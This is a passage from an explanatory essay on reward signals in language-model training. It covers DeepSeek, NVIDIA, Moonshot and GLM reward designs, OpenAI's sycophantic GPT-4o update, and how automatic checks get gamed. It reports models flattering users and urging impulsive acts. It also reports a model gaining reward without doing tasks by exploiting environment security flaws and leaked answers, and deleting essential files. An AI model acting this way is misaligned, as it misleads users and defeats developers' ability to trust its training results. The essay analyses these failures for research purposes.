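This looks like the overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues found, but their reward model was meant to track the gold reward. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model was not meant to track Codeforces results, and DeepSeek had trained it only on questions that did not involve reasoning. The policy could have become more helpful in conversation while losing some of its programming ability, just as Anthropic's small models got worse at standard language tests in 2022.

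DeepSeek interprets the plot as reward hacking, which may well be right, but a policy that learned to give pleasing answers with less careful thought would produce the same two curves. Human ratings of helpfulness from the same run would distinguish the two explanations. If those ratings also fell, the reward model was at fault. If they kept rising, two goals were in conflict, and mixing in more programming questions might have solved the problem.

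The plot also comes from a reward model that learned from another AI system's judgements, and one trained on human labels might have different flaws. Still, under either explanation, DeepSeek could train for thousands of steps on rule-based rewards but chose to stop after a few hundred with the preference reward.

### Who uses which reward in 2026

By June 2026, DeepSeek had dropped conventional reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, notes that RLHF traditionally needs extensive human annotation for tasks that are hard to verify. For these tasks, DeepSeek now uses rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as that reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer jointly. The company reports that this gives very robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

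When one network fills both roles, the judge improves whenever the policy does. But if the network has learned something false, it may write the mistake into an answer and then approve it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining shared many errors, which suggests that this risk is real. The human annotations protect only against the mistakes they happen to cover.

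DeepSeek also changed how it combines different rewards. It trains separate specialists in subjects such as maths and coding, each with its own rewards. A single student model then writes responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for them. With more than ten specialists E, the student minimises

$$L = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where w is the weight given to each specialist. The rewards for chat and for programming therefore never act on the same network during reinforcement learning. If the plot for R1 showed a conflict between two goals, this should reduce it. It would do nothing for a chat specialist whose own reward was wrong.

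NVIDIA initially preferred to train on all kinds of task together. *Nemotron 3 Super* combined 21, including maths, code, chat and safety. This gave stable improvements, while training on one kind at a time made the model much worse at others. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has a similar combined stage with 16 attempts per prompt. NVIDIA calls the whole stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but an ordinary chat has no answer key, so some of these rewards presumably come from a model's judgement. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has a combined stage, then trains specialist teachers for the larger model and teaches their skills to a single student. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also trained specialists for its largest model, then merged their weights and fine-tuned the result.

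The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with pass-or-fail rewards for maths, code and logic puzzles. For creative writing and other subjective tasks, the model compared pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics, as *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) summarises. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot adds generative reward models to tasks that already have a check, such as coding and searching the web. These reward models assess qualities that a test would miss, including whether the response has the right amount of detail and whether the output looks good.

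Moonshot describes these reward models as aligned with "Kimi's values", so the standard comes at least partly from the company. In 2017, the contractors' choices defined what the policy should do, whereas here the developer decides what matters and a model applies that decision. To limit reward hacking, Moonshot uses several rubrics for different kinds of task, so that no single set of preferences determines everything.

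*GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and generative reward models, aiming for correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. It also uses expert human-written responses as examples of good style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic answers. Baldo and colleagues measured the same kind of drift in the stories and counselling replies they studied.

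| Report | Tasks with a checkable result | Open-ended tasks | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Rules and test cases | Conventional reward models trained on AI comparisons and safety labels | Preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Verifiable rewards | Generative reward model that compares two replies | Reinforcement learning to make the judge more accurate |
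| *Kimi K2.5* | Verified rewards, plus generative reward models | Generative reward models | Several alternative rubrics |
| *GLM-5* | Rules and outcome reward models | Generative reward models | Mixed rewards and human-written examples |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and test cases | Rubrics, with the policy as judge | Separate specialists and a few human annotations |

All of the open-ended rewards in the table depend on a model's judgement of which response is better. None works quite like the rewards for Atari or InstructGPT, where a network learned scores directly from large numbers of human choices. Human preferences still enter indirectly, because the language models that act as judges have usually already been trained on human feedback.

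### The GPT-4o update

Closed laboratories disclose less about their rewards, but a failed update to ChatGPT led OpenAI to explain part of its process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses a new version of GPT-4o, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

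Adding a useful signal to the reward can make a model more flattering. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.64. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The order switches at a weight of 40%, without either signal becoming less accurate. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring kind of answer much more common.

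The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked good separately. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user responses than to these impressions, and released the update.

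Among other things, the trial with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just learned to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well. Experiments with simulated judges have the same weakness. The expert testers were more useful because they used a different standard.

By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company later added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even if the measurements looked good.

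### Ratings and comparisons

The incident is stronger evidence about user ratings than about comparisons. A user rating an answer sees no alternative, so someone who receives a flattering answer may never learn that a more honest one was available. The rating also depends on the question and on the user's mood, whereas a comparison holds the prompt fixed. Most users never rate answers, so the ratings come from an unusual group.

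Who judges an answer matters, as well as whether they rate it alone or compare it with another. ChatGPT's users were rating advice about their own lives, and people enjoy hearing that they are right. A paid labeller who reads a stranger's conversation has less reason to prefer flattery. If OpenAI had asked users to choose between two answers to their own questions, they might still have favoured the flattering one. OpenAI's trial did include some side-by-side choices, but the company reported only that the overall results were positive.

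Sharma and colleagues found that comparisons by labellers, too, often favour answers that agree with the user. But OpenAI does not explain how it built its main reward signal. The incident is evidence about comparisons only if that signal came from them, rather than from written rules and an AI judge. In that case, comparisons prevented sycophancy until a different kind of feedback outweighed them.

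### Checks can fail too

Replacing preferences with checks has not ended reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model on large numbers of automatically generated tasks, each with a problem, a working environment and a way to verify the result. Performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning compute. But the model also frequently tried to get the reward without doing the task, sometimes by exploiting security flaws in the software around it and sometimes by finding leaked answers. It also sometimes broke its own environment by accident, for example by deleting essential files.

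In response, DeepSeek isolates each environment more strictly and treats a crash as a failed attempt. It also tests each new task before using it. Several models try to solve the task, and another model reads their attempts to look for errors and ways to cheat. If the task fails this inspection, a repair model fixes it and the inspection starts again. DeepSeek checks tasks again whenever it uses them in a new training run.

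A faulty check is usually easier to repair than a faulty preference. If a model can pass a programming task by reading a file that contains the answers, an engineer can remove the file, and everyone will agree with the fix. If a reward model overrates warm, agreeable answers, the developer has to decide how warm an answer should be and then collect new judgements that reflect that decision. However, a check can reward the wrong thing without any obvious cheating. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, the programs became harder to read and hardly more correct.

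A policy can exploit a rubric reward in two ways. It can satisfy the criteria by mentioning every item on the list without giving a good answer, or it can get the judge to mark a criterion as met when it isn't. Adding criteria can fix particular omissions, but each one increases the compute needed for judging.

### Did preference rewards fail to scale?

The reported use of checks for maths and code is poor evidence that preference rewards failed once reinforcement learning became large. A reliable check would be better than a learned reward at any scale, and learning from comparisons was always meant for tasks without one.

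The evidence from open-ended tasks is more relevant. DeepSeek limited the preference reward for R1 to 400 training steps because it feared reward hacking, and later abandoned conventional reward models even for tasks that are hard to verify. Shen and colleagues found that training stopped helping sooner with a preference reward than with automatic checks. These results suggest that additional compute stops being useful sooner with preference rewards than with good automatic checks.

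Other evidence suggests that developers have kept preference rewards for work that has no checkable answer. NVIDIA still included an RLHF stage in training *Nemotron 3 Nano* and used considerable compute on a better judge for that stage. Moonshot extended its generative reward models beyond conversation to coding and search, where checks already existed. Its 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026) still uses reinforcement learning on general tasks as well as coding and agentic ones.

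This second explanation fits the division of tasks better, while the first helps explain why preference training can be so short. The change isn't a clear success for the original method under either explanation. Developers still need judgements about which response is better, but they increasingly get them from language models and use people to write criteria, supply examples or check the models' judgements. This reduces the need for human labels, but makes it harder to tell whether the policy is learning what people want or what a language model predicts they want.

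The published evidence isn't enough to determine how much each reward contributes. Most developers train on a mixture of datasets and report only what the mixture achieved, as noted in the experiments with Surge AI's data. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the improvement in V4.1-Flash's post-training to better tasks and environments, but its baseline was its own earlier methods rather than training with more human comparisons. The most detailed reports also come from companies that release their models' weights. OpenAI has described its reward signals only in general terms, so human comparisons could play a much larger or a smaller part in ChatGPT than they did in DeepSeek-R1.
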